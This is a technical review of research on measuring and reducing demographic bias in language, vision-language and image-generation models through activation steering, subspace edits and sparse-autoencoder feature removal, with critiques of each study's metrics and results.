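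Nguyen and Tan searched for a subspace rather than taking a difference of averages. The subspace was a set of 500 directions that would together carry the applicant's race. They trained it so that copying one applicant's values within the subspace into another applicant's activation would have the same effect on the decision as swapping the names. In the best case, copying the values and swapping the names led to the same decision 85% of the time.

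The bias score measures how much decisions vary across four racial groups when the qualifications stay the same. Replacing each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races reduced the score by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. Removing the subspace reduced it by 81% in admissions, but made the model reject everyone in hiring. Removing 500 random directions also made the model reject everyone, so the damage may come from deleting about a quarter of the activation's dimensions rather than from deleting information about race.

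Editing the subspace found in admissions also reduced bias in hiring, by 63%. But when the admissions profile was a bulleted list, averaging over races cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. The bias score still fell by two thirds because the model rejected nearly everyone, regardless of race, so the score alone would be misleading.

Karvonen and Marks used artificial scenarios partly to test whether their edit would avoid this problem, and the edit transferred well to real résumés. They used larger models and edited one direction per attribute at every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited many directions at one layer. Any of these differences could explain the better results.

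### Side effects on other behaviour

Exam questions can miss other kinds of damage. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, taking initiative and disclosing uncertainty, in three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They added the direction for one behaviour at a time, at several strengths. Another language model rated the resulting text from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

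Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 of the others on average, depending on the model. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. A trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation.

Developers sometimes try to predict side effects by checking whether a new direction resembles the direction for another behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. In this study, similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that side effects often depend on which of the two behaviours is steered, while the similarity score is the same either way. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly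 affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

Ong and colleagues made better forecasts by using ordinary text to estimate how a change at one layer would spread to a later one. For the largest predicted side effects, this method was right 68% to 78% of the time about whether a behaviour would increase or decrease. Always guessing the more common outcome was right 50% to 58% of the time.

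These experiments added directions and did not test midpoint edits, which might have smaller side effects because they keep activations within a normal range. But the higher interview rates in Gemma-3 12B look like a side effect, and would be easy to miss in a study that reported only gaps and exam scores.

### Groups that the edit leaves out

Removing race and gender may leave a model biased against another group. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on candidate profiles for 177 occupations. On average, post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Comparisons of ten models before and after post-training showed that it had amplified all three effects.

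The researchers found a possible cause in Olmo 3's public post-training data. In its safety examples, content that advocated equality was 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. Post-training changed activations in a similar way. In the last layer of Olmo 3 32B, it shifted the contributions of gender and race in favour of hiring women and Black candidates, and the contribution of disability against hiring disabled candidates.

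A developer who edited only race and gender in such a model would remove two advantages for historically disadvantaged groups but keep the penalty for disabled people. Adding a disability direction to the edit might remove that penalty, but Karvonen and Marks did not test this. A model that can't represent disability may also be unable to respond properly when an applicant asks for a sign language interpreter. Wang and colleagues note that American disability law requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation, not just identical treatment.

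### When a model overlooks race

The main argument against erasing race from a model is that the model may need to recognise race to avoid a stereotype. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B before and after post-training with two kinds of prompt. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed with a stereotype, such as a link between "black" and "revolver". Implicit prompts asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

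| Stereotyped responses | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% |

A model that paired the words at random would score 50% on the implicit test. Post-training taught the model to reject stereotypes when asked about them, but made it more likely to reproduce them when pairing words.

To find out why, Sun and colleagues took the smaller Llama 3 8B and patched its activations for "black" and "white" into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. With activations from the implicit prompts, the version before post-training was very slightly more likely to answer race, and the post-trained version was more likely to answer colour. The researchers suggest that a model that doesn't represent the words as racial also doesn't apply its safety training. A test with names supports this.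 When the implicit prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the 70B model's stereotyped responses fell to 38.5%, below the neutral 50%.

They then tried to strengthen the 8B model's representation of race. Replacing its activations for "black" and "white" with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced stereotyped pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the early layers on 431 examples that treated the two words as racial reduced such pairings to 42.3%. The same fine-tuning lowered the share of biased answers on BBQ questions about race from 46.5% to 26.4%, but it also raised the share of responses that gave no answer from 0.7% to 3.7%, which can itself make a model look less biased. Fine-tuning the late layers raised the share that gave no answer to 17.4%.

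It is debatable whether a model expresses a racial stereotype when it treats "black" as a colour and pairs it with "revolver". Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if it could plausibly be interpreted as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That standard is reasonable for text that people will read. However, the experiment covers two unusually ambiguous words in one family of models, and it doesn't show that hiding race makes hiring decisions worse.

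### Adding a dialect direction

Removing a direction could also do harm when the bias concerns dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six open models would continue a text in the dialect it began in. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". A midpoint edit would move both dialects to the same position, making it harder for a model to match the user's dialect. The study therefore added a direction pointing towards African American English.

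The researchers calculated the direction from 7,000 pairs of tweets, each with an original in African American English and a translation into standard English. They then blurred the dialect words in a prompt with random noise and restored the activations one layer at a time. The four layers whose restoration most strongly shifted the model towards the matching dialect received the edit:

h′ = h + βwu

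Here h is the activation at one of these layers, u is the dialect direction at that layer, w gives more weight to layers with larger effects, and β sets the overall strength.

Before steering, the models chose the continuation in African American English between 30% and 44% of the time when the context was in that dialect. Steering raised this to between 50% and 66%. The best alternative, fine-tuning a small set of added weights, raised it to between 42% and 54%. The models' choices in standard English contexts changed by less than 3 percentage points. The models became less than 5% worse at predicting standard English, as measured by perplexity, except for Phi-3, which became 19% worse.

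Steering also made the models more consistent when they classified a post's sentiment, though much of the inconsistency remained. They gave both versions of a post the same label 51% to 80% of the time before steering and 63% to 86% of the time afterwards.

Three native speakers of African American English compared continuations of 200 texts without knowing which ones came from the steered model. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the dialect in 73% of comparisons and the original in 10%. They also flagged fewer of the steered continuations as exaggerated. The speakers were members of the research team, so ratings by outsiders would be more convincing. Earlier research that the study cites found that many Black users want to choose when a model writes in the dialect, which is a reason to make such an edit optional.

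The study did not test decisions about people. If a hiring model penalised a cover letter for its dialect, adding this direction would push the model's activations further towards that dialect and might increase the penalty.

### Choosing between blindness and awareness

These results conflict less than they appear to. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, the models could easily infer race from names or colleges, which changed their decisions, and hiding race removed most of the difference. In the word-pairing experiment, the model treated the words as colours, so there was little racial information to hide, and making race more salient helped.

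Post-training may teach a model to avoid disadvantaging Black people whenever it recognises race. That would explain both the low rate of stereotyped pairings with names and the interview gaps in favour of Black candidates, though neither study tested this. If this explanation is right, hiding race would also stop the model from suppressing stereotypes.

Whether to hide or highlight a group should therefore depend on the task. Hiding it makes most sense when the correct answer is the same for both versions of a counterfactual pair, as when deciding whom to interview among applicants with identical qualifications. Highlighting it is better when the correct answer depends on the group, as when continuing a text in the user's dialect or arranging an accommodation. It may also be better when a model writes freely about people and has to notice potentially offensive phrases.

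A single hiring assistant may both screen applicants and write text, so a permanent edit could improve its decisions but worsen its writing. None of these studies applied both repairs to the same tasks. A direct comparison would test three versions of one model: unedited, with race moved to the midpoint, and fine-tuned to be more aware of race. Each version would screen the same paired résumés and complete the same word pairings, using both names and ambiguous words. If the midpoint edit closed the interview gap but increased stereotyped pairings with names, developers would need to apply it during screening and turn it off for writing.

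## Finding and switching off the features behind a stereotype

A developer who edits a demographic direction has to choose the groups in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks each activation down into thousands of candidate concepts, called features, which a person can inspect and switch off one at a time. This might uncover a bias nobody was looking for, and it might let a developer remove a stereotype about women without stopping the model from recognising women's names.

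### Why single neurons mix concepts

D'Souza suggests that removing neurons did little to reduce stereotypes because each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. A model has to represent far more concepts than there are numbers in an activation, so it uses overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

An activation with only two numbers might have to represent three concepts, such as nursing, women and football. The model could give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced around a circle. Each concept then changes the first number, so setting that number to zero interferes with all three.

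The concepts can still be recovered if few of them occur together. For a text about nursing, the activation is (1, 0). Multiplying it by each direction gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative results with zero leaves only nursing. For a text about nursing and women, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the same steps give 0.5, 0.5 and 0. This recovers the right two concepts, but at half strength. If all three occur at once, the directions cancel out and the information is lost.

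### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

A sparse autoencoder learns suitable directions from a large number of activations. It encodes an activation x as a list of feature strengths f, then decodes that list into an approximate copy x̂:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b

x = x̂ + ε

Here eᵢ and cᵢ determine when feature i becomes active, vᵢ is the direction it adds, b is a constant, and ε is the reconstruction error, meaning whatever the features fail to capture. Training typically minimises

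‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second penalises total feature strength, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

To switch off feature i, an investigator subtracts fᵢvᵢ from the activation. Some studies instead remove the feature from the copy x̂ and pass on the rest, which also discards ε. The output may then change because ε is missing, not because the feature is off.

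The training does not specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. People or other language models label the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate each one most strongly.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses'. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

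The researchers used integrated gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy, which produced a list of 67 features. They read the texts that activated each one and checked which words it made more likely. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, such as those that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies, and set them to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

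| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would match it 50% of the time. Removing the features came close to this without labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The researchers could not repeat the procedure with neurons because almost none were interpretable. They selected the neurons in the table using the balanced data, an advantage the feature method did not have.

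The result supports D'Souza's expectation that removing features works better than removing neurons. But the task was unusually favourable because it used only two professions, a tiny model and a gender signal that a reader could easily recognise.

Later work improved parts of the procedure. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialised for rare concepts and raised accuracy for the worst group from 76.0% to 88.5%. The better autoencoders may not account for the whole gain, because the paper selected features with the balanced data, whereas the 76.0% matches the result that Marks and colleagues obtained by human judgment. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) trained a sparse linear classifier on features from the same kind of biographies, and needed fewer features and much less computing time than the original method.

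### Anthropic's test on Claude 3 Sonnet

Later in 2024, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* tested 29 features related to social bias and politics, selected from an autoencoder with 34 million features. The researchers strengthened or weakened each of the 29 while a full chatbot, Claude 3 Sonnet, answered multiple-choice questions, including the BBQ questions about social groups. Steering strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that range.

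Two features gave encouraging results. Strengthening "Multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 reduced the overall bias score by about 3%, with drops of 17% for age and 7% for disability, and did not lower accuracy on BBQ. Strengthening "Neutrality and impartiality" also tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories, but slightly reduced accuracy.

Other features had effects that their labels did not suggest. Raising "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while one about immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 3.9%. A feature's label describes the texts that activate it, and Anthropic concluded that the label doesn't reliably predict the effect of strengthening the feature.

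*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) shows how steering with a feature for awareness of bias could increase bias. The prompt asked Claude to complete a sentence that began "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, Claude offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". With the "Gender bias awareness" feature set to 5, it wrote "she answered politely" and explained that women have historically dominated nursing. At 12, it rambled about men in elementary teaching.

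Prompting had side effects too. When Claude was told to hold various views on abortion, its share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 13% to 83%, but its share of anti-immigration answers also ranged from 16% to 51%. Anthropic found prompting and steering comparable in these limited experiments, and didn't compare either with directions calculated from group averages.

### Can a model lose a stereotype and still recognise names?

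Recognising that Lakshmanan is probably an Asian name can be useful in translation or search, but assuming that a janitor is Hispanic is a stereotype. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) asked whether a model can lose such stereotypes and still recognise names. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google.

Each prompt listed eight words, and the model had to write a label after each one. Two tasks used words from a set of 400 names, with four races or two genders as the labels. The other three used words from a set of 41 professions, with races, genders or five levels of education as the labels. The model had no option to decline, even when the task was to assign a race to a profession such as "janitor".

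For names, the researchers measured accuracy. For professions, they measured how far the model's answers were from a target mix:

D = Σ P(c) × log₂ [ P(c) ÷ R(c) ]

P(c) is the share of answers with label c, and R(c) is its target share. The target for race and gender was an even split, and the target for education came from US labour statistics. The gender score for nurses is 1 if the model always labels them female, 0.46 if it does so seven times out of eight, and 0 if the labels are evenly split.

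The researchers selected features in two ways. The attribution method used integrated gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the probability of the label the model gave. The correlation method looked for features whose strength rose or fell with a particular label, whether or not they influenced the answer. With both methods, the researchers set the top 100 features in each layer to zero. For the race and gender results below, they chose the features using names and then tested the effect on professions.

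| Bias | How features were chosen | Score before | Score after | Change in bias | Name accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Attribution | 0.686 | 0.644 | −6.1% | 87.3% to 88.0% |
| Gender | Correlation | 0.686 | 0.656 | −4.4% | 87.3% to 87.5% |
| Race | Attribution | 0.910 | 0.599 | −34.2% | 94.9% to 92.9% |
| Race | Correlation | 0.910 | 1.125 | +23.6% | 94.9% to 95.2% |
| Education | Attribution | 1.692 | 2.969 | +75.5% | not applicable |
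| Education | Correlation | 1.692 | 1.172 | −30.7% | not applicable |

In relative terms, the attribution method raised accuracy on the gender of names by 0.8% and lowered accuracy on race by 2.1%. Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition use separate mechanisms, so a developer can reduce stereotyping without destroying recognition.

The table is weak evidence of a reduction in gender bias. Most professions' scores did not change, and the average fell almost entirely because of cook (down 0.59), CEO (down 0.54) and supervisor (down 0.54). Each profession appeared only eight times. If a profession had always received the same gender, changing one answer out of seven or eight would lower its score by exactly these amounts. The 6.1% reduction therefore seems to come from about three changed answers out of 328.

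A separate test, Winogender, offers better support. The model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to in a set of sentences. In 240 of them, the pronoun conflicts with the stereotype for the occupation. Removing the features chosen by attribution raised accuracy on these from 69.6% to 79.6%. The other ways of choosing features raised it to between 78% and 79%, so the choice of method made little difference. Removing random features would show whether the choice matters at all.

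The reduction in racial bias is larger and involves more professions. The scores for sheriff and engineer fell by 1.45 and 1.27, although those for janitor and carpenter rose by 0.36 and 0.26. In one of the two prompt formats, the model could lose part of a racial stereotype and still recognise names. In the other, where it had to write the label before the word, every method of removing race features increased racial bias and reduced name accuracy.

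### Prior collapse

Education bias rose under the attribution method because the model began to give nearly the same answer for different professions. Before the edit, it assigned teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25%. Afterwards, it always chose a bachelor's. For counsellors, its answers went from 75% master's to 86% bachelor's. Shan and Mueller call this prior collapse because the model falls back on its prior, the answer it would favour without any information about the profession.

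The attribution method selects the features that most affect the answer. In this task, those probably include features that encode which qualifications a job requires, so removing them takes away knowledge along with any stereotype. Losing some information about the profession can improve the scores for race and gender, where the target is an even split in every profession, but it worsens the score for education, where the right answer differs between jobs.

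The correlation method spread the answers out instead of collapsing them. The answers for teachers became 12% high school, 38% bachelor's and 50% master's. Those for lawyers went from 100% doctoral to 43% doctoral, 29% master's and 29% bachelor's. Shan and Mueller present this as closer to demographic reality, but American lawyers normally hold a professional doctorate in law, so the original answer for lawyers was arguably better. The average score can therefore fall even when the method introduces new mistakes of this kind.

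### Features for dates and computer code

The features with the most influence on race and gender were rarely about race or gender. Among the strongest interpretable features, two responded to numbers and dates, two to programming syntax and one to technical descriptions of algorithms. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model associates formal or technical language with competence, and competence with certain groups. If so, these features act as proxies, and a search for demographic words would miss them.

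I would expect similar features to appear for a duller reason.

The prompts specified a list of exactly eight lines, each with a hyphen, which looks more like code or a data table than ordinary prose. Features for structured text may simply help the model produce that format. Consistent with this, removing attribution features raised the perplexity of the output by 30% on average, compared with 4% for correlation features. The race edit in the table was an exception, with a rise of only 3.4%. Testing the same features in ordinary sentences about workers would help distinguish between the two explanations.

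### Social features in models that process pictures

Vision-language models connect pictures with text. CLIP, for example, scores how well a picture matches a description, so a program can use it to search for "a photo of a CEO". An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of CLIP's image and text encoders. (Researchers also use them inside image generators.)

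The autoencoders trained without demographic labels, but finding the social features required them. The method, called DebiasLens, looks for features that are active in nearly all examples of one group and do not meet that threshold for any other group. It sets the strongest such feature for each group to zero and mixes the decoded result x̂ with the original activation x:

x′ = αx̂ + (1 − α)x

The researchers generally used α = 0.6. Their main measure, Max Skew, is higher when the search results are further from an even mix of groups. Editing the text encoder of one version of CLIP reduced gender skew from 33.5 to 16.2 for occupations and from 32.5 to 8.1 for stereotyped descriptions. Two existing methods without interpretable features had lower skew for occupations, at 10.2 and 14.5.

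An and colleagues also switched off random features in the image encoder, a check that many studies of this kind lack.

| Skew measured | Random features off | Matching social features off |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14.1 | 13.9 |
| Age | 95.8 | 83.2 |
| Race | 61.0 | 55.8 |

The age and race features clearly had effects of their own. The gender features did barely better than random ones, so most of the improvement in gender skew probably came from replacing part of the activation with an imperfect copy. That copy also loses other information. CLIP's accuracy on a set of ten easily recognised kinds of object fell from 99.5% to 59.1% with α = 1, but only to 97.5% with α = 0.6.

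In InternVL2, which answers questions about pictures, the edit reduced the share of questions with significantly different answers for men and women by 40% to 50%, with a modest loss of general ability. A classifier could still identify gender from CLIP's edited activations with 95.2% accuracy, compared with 95.9% before the edit. The edit therefore largely preserves the information needed to recognize gender, but later parts of a system could still use that information.

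### Wrong labels and missing computation

A feature's label can be wrong for the texts being studied. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found a feature with the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" that responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes. Another, labeled as being about highway development, responded to terms for blood flow, apparently because of the word "bypass". They had a language model write new labels based on clinical text.

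Even an accurate label doesn't show whether removing a feature will reduce bias. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) selected features from three models, choosing those that responded differently to stereotyped and other answers. Of 139 features with public labels, 123 had labels that matched the social category they were selected for. But removing a single feature sometimes reduced bias and sometimes increased it, and neither the feature's layer nor its similarity to particular words was useful for predicting which.

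The results also depended on the autoencoder. With one autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B, removing a feature changed the bias score by −0.055 on average, and 62.5% of removals reduced bias. With another for the same model, the average change was +0.0002, and 43.4% of removals reduced bias. The autoencoders differ in several ways, including their training languages and how many features are active at once, so the cause is unclear. Removals increased disability bias by 0.280 on average with the first autoencoder and reduced it by 0.090 with one for Gemma-2-9B. An investigator who used only one autoencoder could easily mistake a property of the autoencoder for a property of the model.

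The features don't capture all of the model's computation. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained, the error ε accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and removing the errors in the running total between layers severely disrupted the model on a grammar task. A stereotype could persist in this error after someone has switched off every suspicious feature. Shan and Mueller could not attempt their edit on Llama models because the available autoencoders gave attribution scores that were zero or too low to use.

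### Reducing one bias and raising another

The correlation edit that reduced education bias by 30.7% also raised racial bias by 3%. In CLIP's image encoder, with α = 1, switching off age features left racial skew at 63.0, compared with 57.6 for switching off random features. But with α = 0.6, switching off age features left racial skew slightly lower than switching off random ones.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues tested 2,480 features and found none whose removal had a consistent effect across social categories. Between 6% and 18% of the features, depending on the autoencoder, had consistent effects across English, Spanish and Dutch. If removing a feature reduces age stereotypes in English, it may therefore do so in Spanish too, but a developer shouldn't assume that it also reduces stereotypes about disability.

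An overall bias score can also improve for the wrong reason. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* examined steering against social bias more generally. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs as intended in models without fine-tuning, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and the overall scores did not show this.

### Features against a simple instruction

Switching off features takes far more work than adding a sentence to the prompt, so it should achieve something the sentence cannot. Ahsan and Wallace compared the two methods in versions of Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion weights. They first found a feature in each model that responded to mentions of Black patients, but also to cocaine use and incarceration. Strengthening this feature raised the share of predictions that a patient would become belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80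 in the larger one, while strengthening features for White patients changed it by at most 9 points. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race.

They then asked the models to invent patients with particular conditions. This table gives the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | Original | With an instruction against stereotypes | With the feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
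| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching off the feature reduced the share more in every case. Fibroids are more common among Black women and the comparison had no target share, so a lower share isn't automatically better, although 99% is clearly an exaggeration.

The ranking reversed on more realistic tasks, in which the models assessed a patient's risk from hospital notes or decided whether to give pain medication. Ahsan and Wallace changed only the patient's stated race and measured how far this shifted the model's answer toward "yes" or "no". An instruction to make no assumptions based on race significantly reduced the difference in four of five tests, and overcorrected in the test on cocaine abuse. Switching off seven to nine race features had no effect in three tests and only a slight effect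 in the other two, and doing so in five layers at once worked no better.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be concentrated in a few features when a model invents a patient, but spread across many features and mixed with medical concepts when it reasons about a long note. If so, removing more of the racial information would also remove medical information that the model needs.

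## Explaining and correcting bias in image generators

An image generator given the prompt "a photo of a CEO" has to fill in the CEO's sex, age and race. Researchers have adapted probes, patching, steering and sparse autoencoders to find where in the model this happens and to change the result. On a standard test, the best corrections bring images of heavily male or female occupations close to an even split. They are less effective for race, and ordinary-looking prompts can bring some of the bias back.

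### How the CEO gets a face

Most versions of Stable Diffusion remove noise with a U-Net, a network that shrinks its representation of the picture to a coarse grid, called the bottleneck, and then enlarges it again. Many of its blocks contain both cross-attention, which brings information from the prompt into each region of the picture, and self-attention, which moves information between regions.

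The word "CEO" and the starting noise could both affect the sex of the person in the picture. If most training pictures with "CEO" in the caption showed men, the word may push every region of the picture towards a man through cross-attention. The network must also somehow turn random differences in the noise into a specific person.

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, studied how this happens in Stable Diffusion 1.5, using prompts such as "a photo of a person" that name no occupation. They saved the activations after every attention layer at every step, used a classifier to label each finished picture, and trained probes to predict the label from the activations. For gender, the probes were more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, with a peak near the middle of the network. They suggest that the noise happens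 to favour certain features in different places, such as a hairstyle in one and lipstick in another, and that self-attention combines these cues into one consistent person.

To test whether the network uses this information, they also steered the activations in the same blocks, either after self-attention or after cross-attention. The original model's pictures of people in four occupations had an average gender split of about 90 to 10. Steering after self-attention brought it to about 56 to 44, and steering after cross-attention only to about 76 to 24. Retraining the self-attention layers, however, worked only slightly better for gender than retraining the cross-attention layers, and worse for age and race.

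Zaleska and colleagues also argue that a model's default choices work differently from its responses to explicit requests. A probe could distinguish pictures of men generated from the prompt "a photo of a person" from those generated from "a photo of a man" with 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 71% for women and 89% for younger people. The simplest explanation may be that the word "man" itself affects the activations, even if the network then draws a man in much the same way. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about studies that locate bias by comparing prompts for a "male CEO" and a "female CEO".

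### Measuring the mix of people

Several of these studies measure bias with the fairness discrepancy (FD), the distance between the mix of groups in the pictures and a target mix:

FD = √ Σ (p − t)²

The sum is over the groups, where p is a group's share of the pictures and t is its target share. If 90% of the CEOs are men and the target is 50%, the men's share is 0.4 too high and the women's share is 0.4 too low, so FD = √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57.

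| Gender split | FD from an even split |
|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.14 |
| 75 to 25 | 0.35 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.57 |
| 100 to 0 | 0.71 |

The highest possible score against an even target rises to 0.82 with three groups and 0.87 with four, so scores for gender and race are not directly comparable. The result also depends on whether the researcher scores each occupation separately. A model that drew only male doctors and only female nurses would score a perfect 0 if the researcher pooled the two sets of pictures, but 0.71 if they scored each set and averaged the results.

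In practice, p is the average of a classifier's probabilities, so a hundred faces that the classifier rates as 50% likely to be male would also score 0.

The usual target is an equal share for every group, which has an odd consequence for age. Zaleska and colleagues define "young" as under 20, "adult" as 20 to 59 and "old" as 60 or over. To score perfectly, a model would have to make a third of its doctors and firefighters look under 20.

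### Maps of where a word acts

Cross-attention offers a way to see which parts of a picture a word affects. For a region r and a word w, the network computes the weight

a(r, w) = exp(q_r · k_w / √d) ÷ Σ_w′ exp(q_r · k_w′ / √d)

where q_r is a list of d numbers computed from the region, k_w is a list computed from the word, and the sum runs over all the words. A cross-attention map adds up a word's weights over all layers, attention heads and steps, and displays the totals as a heat map over the picture. The map for "stethoscope" should be brightest around the doctor's neck and chest. Software can also make a map for a word that was not in the prompt, by computing that word's list separately.

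Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues (2025), in *BIASMAP*, used such maps to look for stereotypes in Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each picture, BiasMap makes one map for the occupation and one for a demographic concept such as gender. It keeps the brightest 30% of each map and calculates

overlap = area in both maps ÷ area in either map

Two areas of this size placed independently at random would have an overlap of about 0.09 ÷ 0.51 = 0.18. The average overlap for gender across 20 occupations was 0.363, so roughly half of each area coincided with the other.

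At every step, BiasMap calculates which small change to the noisy picture would reduce the overlap and adjusts the network's noise estimate accordingly. The table compares BiasMap with a method that balances the pictures by adding demographic instructions to the prompt. The gender gap is the difference between the shares of men and women.

| Method | Overlap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.363 | 0.59 |
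| Balancing through the prompt | 0.393 | 0.14 |
| BiasMap | 0.215 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.189 | 0.16 |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a model can produce balanced pictures while its internal concepts of gender and occupation remain entangled. But the figures could also mean that overlap is a poor measure of bias. Across the 20 occupations, the correlation between overlap and the gender gap in the original model is about −0.3. Journalists had an almost even gender split and an overlap of 0.434, while mechanics had a gender gap of 0.88 and the lowest overlap, 0.175. Every prompt asked for "the face of" a worker, which could lead both maps to highlight the face even when the occupation has no stereotype.

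In a closer look at five occupations, the overlap was also lowest near the bottleneck, which is unexpected because that is around where Zaleska and colleagues found gender easiest to read from the activations. As a check on the measure, Chakraborty and colleagues showed that the map for "race" overlaps more with the map for "ethnicity" (0.40) than with that for "language" (0.25). This confirms that words with related meanings have similar maps, but it does not test whether the overlap detects stereotypes.

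As an explanation, then, a cross-attention map is more useful for showing where a word acts than for showing that its effect is biased.

### Scaling the features for a group

*Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffLens, a method that edits the U-Net's bottleneck. The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder with several thousand features on the bottleneck's activations, using 100,000 pictures that Stable Diffusion generated.

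DiffLens then trains a small classifier to predict the person's gender, age group or race from the bottleneck's activations. It uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's prediction, adds up these scores over 1,000 pictures and all the steps, and selects the features with the highest totals (30 in the main tests). The scores explain the classifier's prediction, so they don't by themselves show that the generator uses the same features. This can be tested by changing the features and looking at the resulting pictures.

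The change consists of multiplying each selected feature's strength by a number β:

h′ = h + Σᵢ (β − 1) sᵢvᵢ

Here h is the original activation, sᵢ is the strength of feature i, and vᵢ is the direction it adds. With β = 1.5, each selected feature contributes 1.5 times as much as before. The rest of the activation stays the same, including anything the autoencoder didn't capture.

To balance a set of pictures, DiffLens picks a group at random for each batch, with equal chances, and strengthens that group's features. Shi and colleagues set β between 1.4 and 1.5 for gender, 3 for old people, 5 for Black people, and 1.5 for Asian and Indian people. They left the features for White people and the other age groups unchanged. DiffLens therefore balances the set by pushing different batches towards different groups. The model doesn't become neutral about who a CEO is, and an even mix depends on suitable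 values of β.

The selected features often corresponded to visible traits. One gender feature controlled short hair and another controlled a moustache. A feature for a face turned to the side affected both gender and age, apparently because the model often generates older men in that pose.

Shi and colleagues tested DiffLens on Stable Diffusion with four occupations (doctor, firefighter, nurse and receptionist) and 500 pictures of each. The average FD for gender fell from 0.564 to 0.046, equivalent to a 90–10 split becoming about 53–47. The average fell from 0.752 to 0.049 for age, but only from 0.558 to 0.401 for race. If White people were the largest group and the other three groups had equal shares, the White share would have fallen from about 73% to 60%.

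The researchers suggest that race is harder to define and classify from appearance, and that imbalances in the data may have made learning unstable. The form of the edit could also contribute. Multiplying a feature by 5 does nothing if its strength is zero, so scaling has little effect if the features for a minority group are rarely active in ordinary pictures.

The edits did not worsen image quality as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the usual metric, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. FID, for which lower is better, fell from 120.1 to 112.8 after the gender edit and to 99.2 after the age edit, and hardly changed after the race edit. Some of the improvement may come from the new mix of people, since FID also improves when the generated pictures come closer to matching the variety of the photographs.

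### What the sparse features contribute

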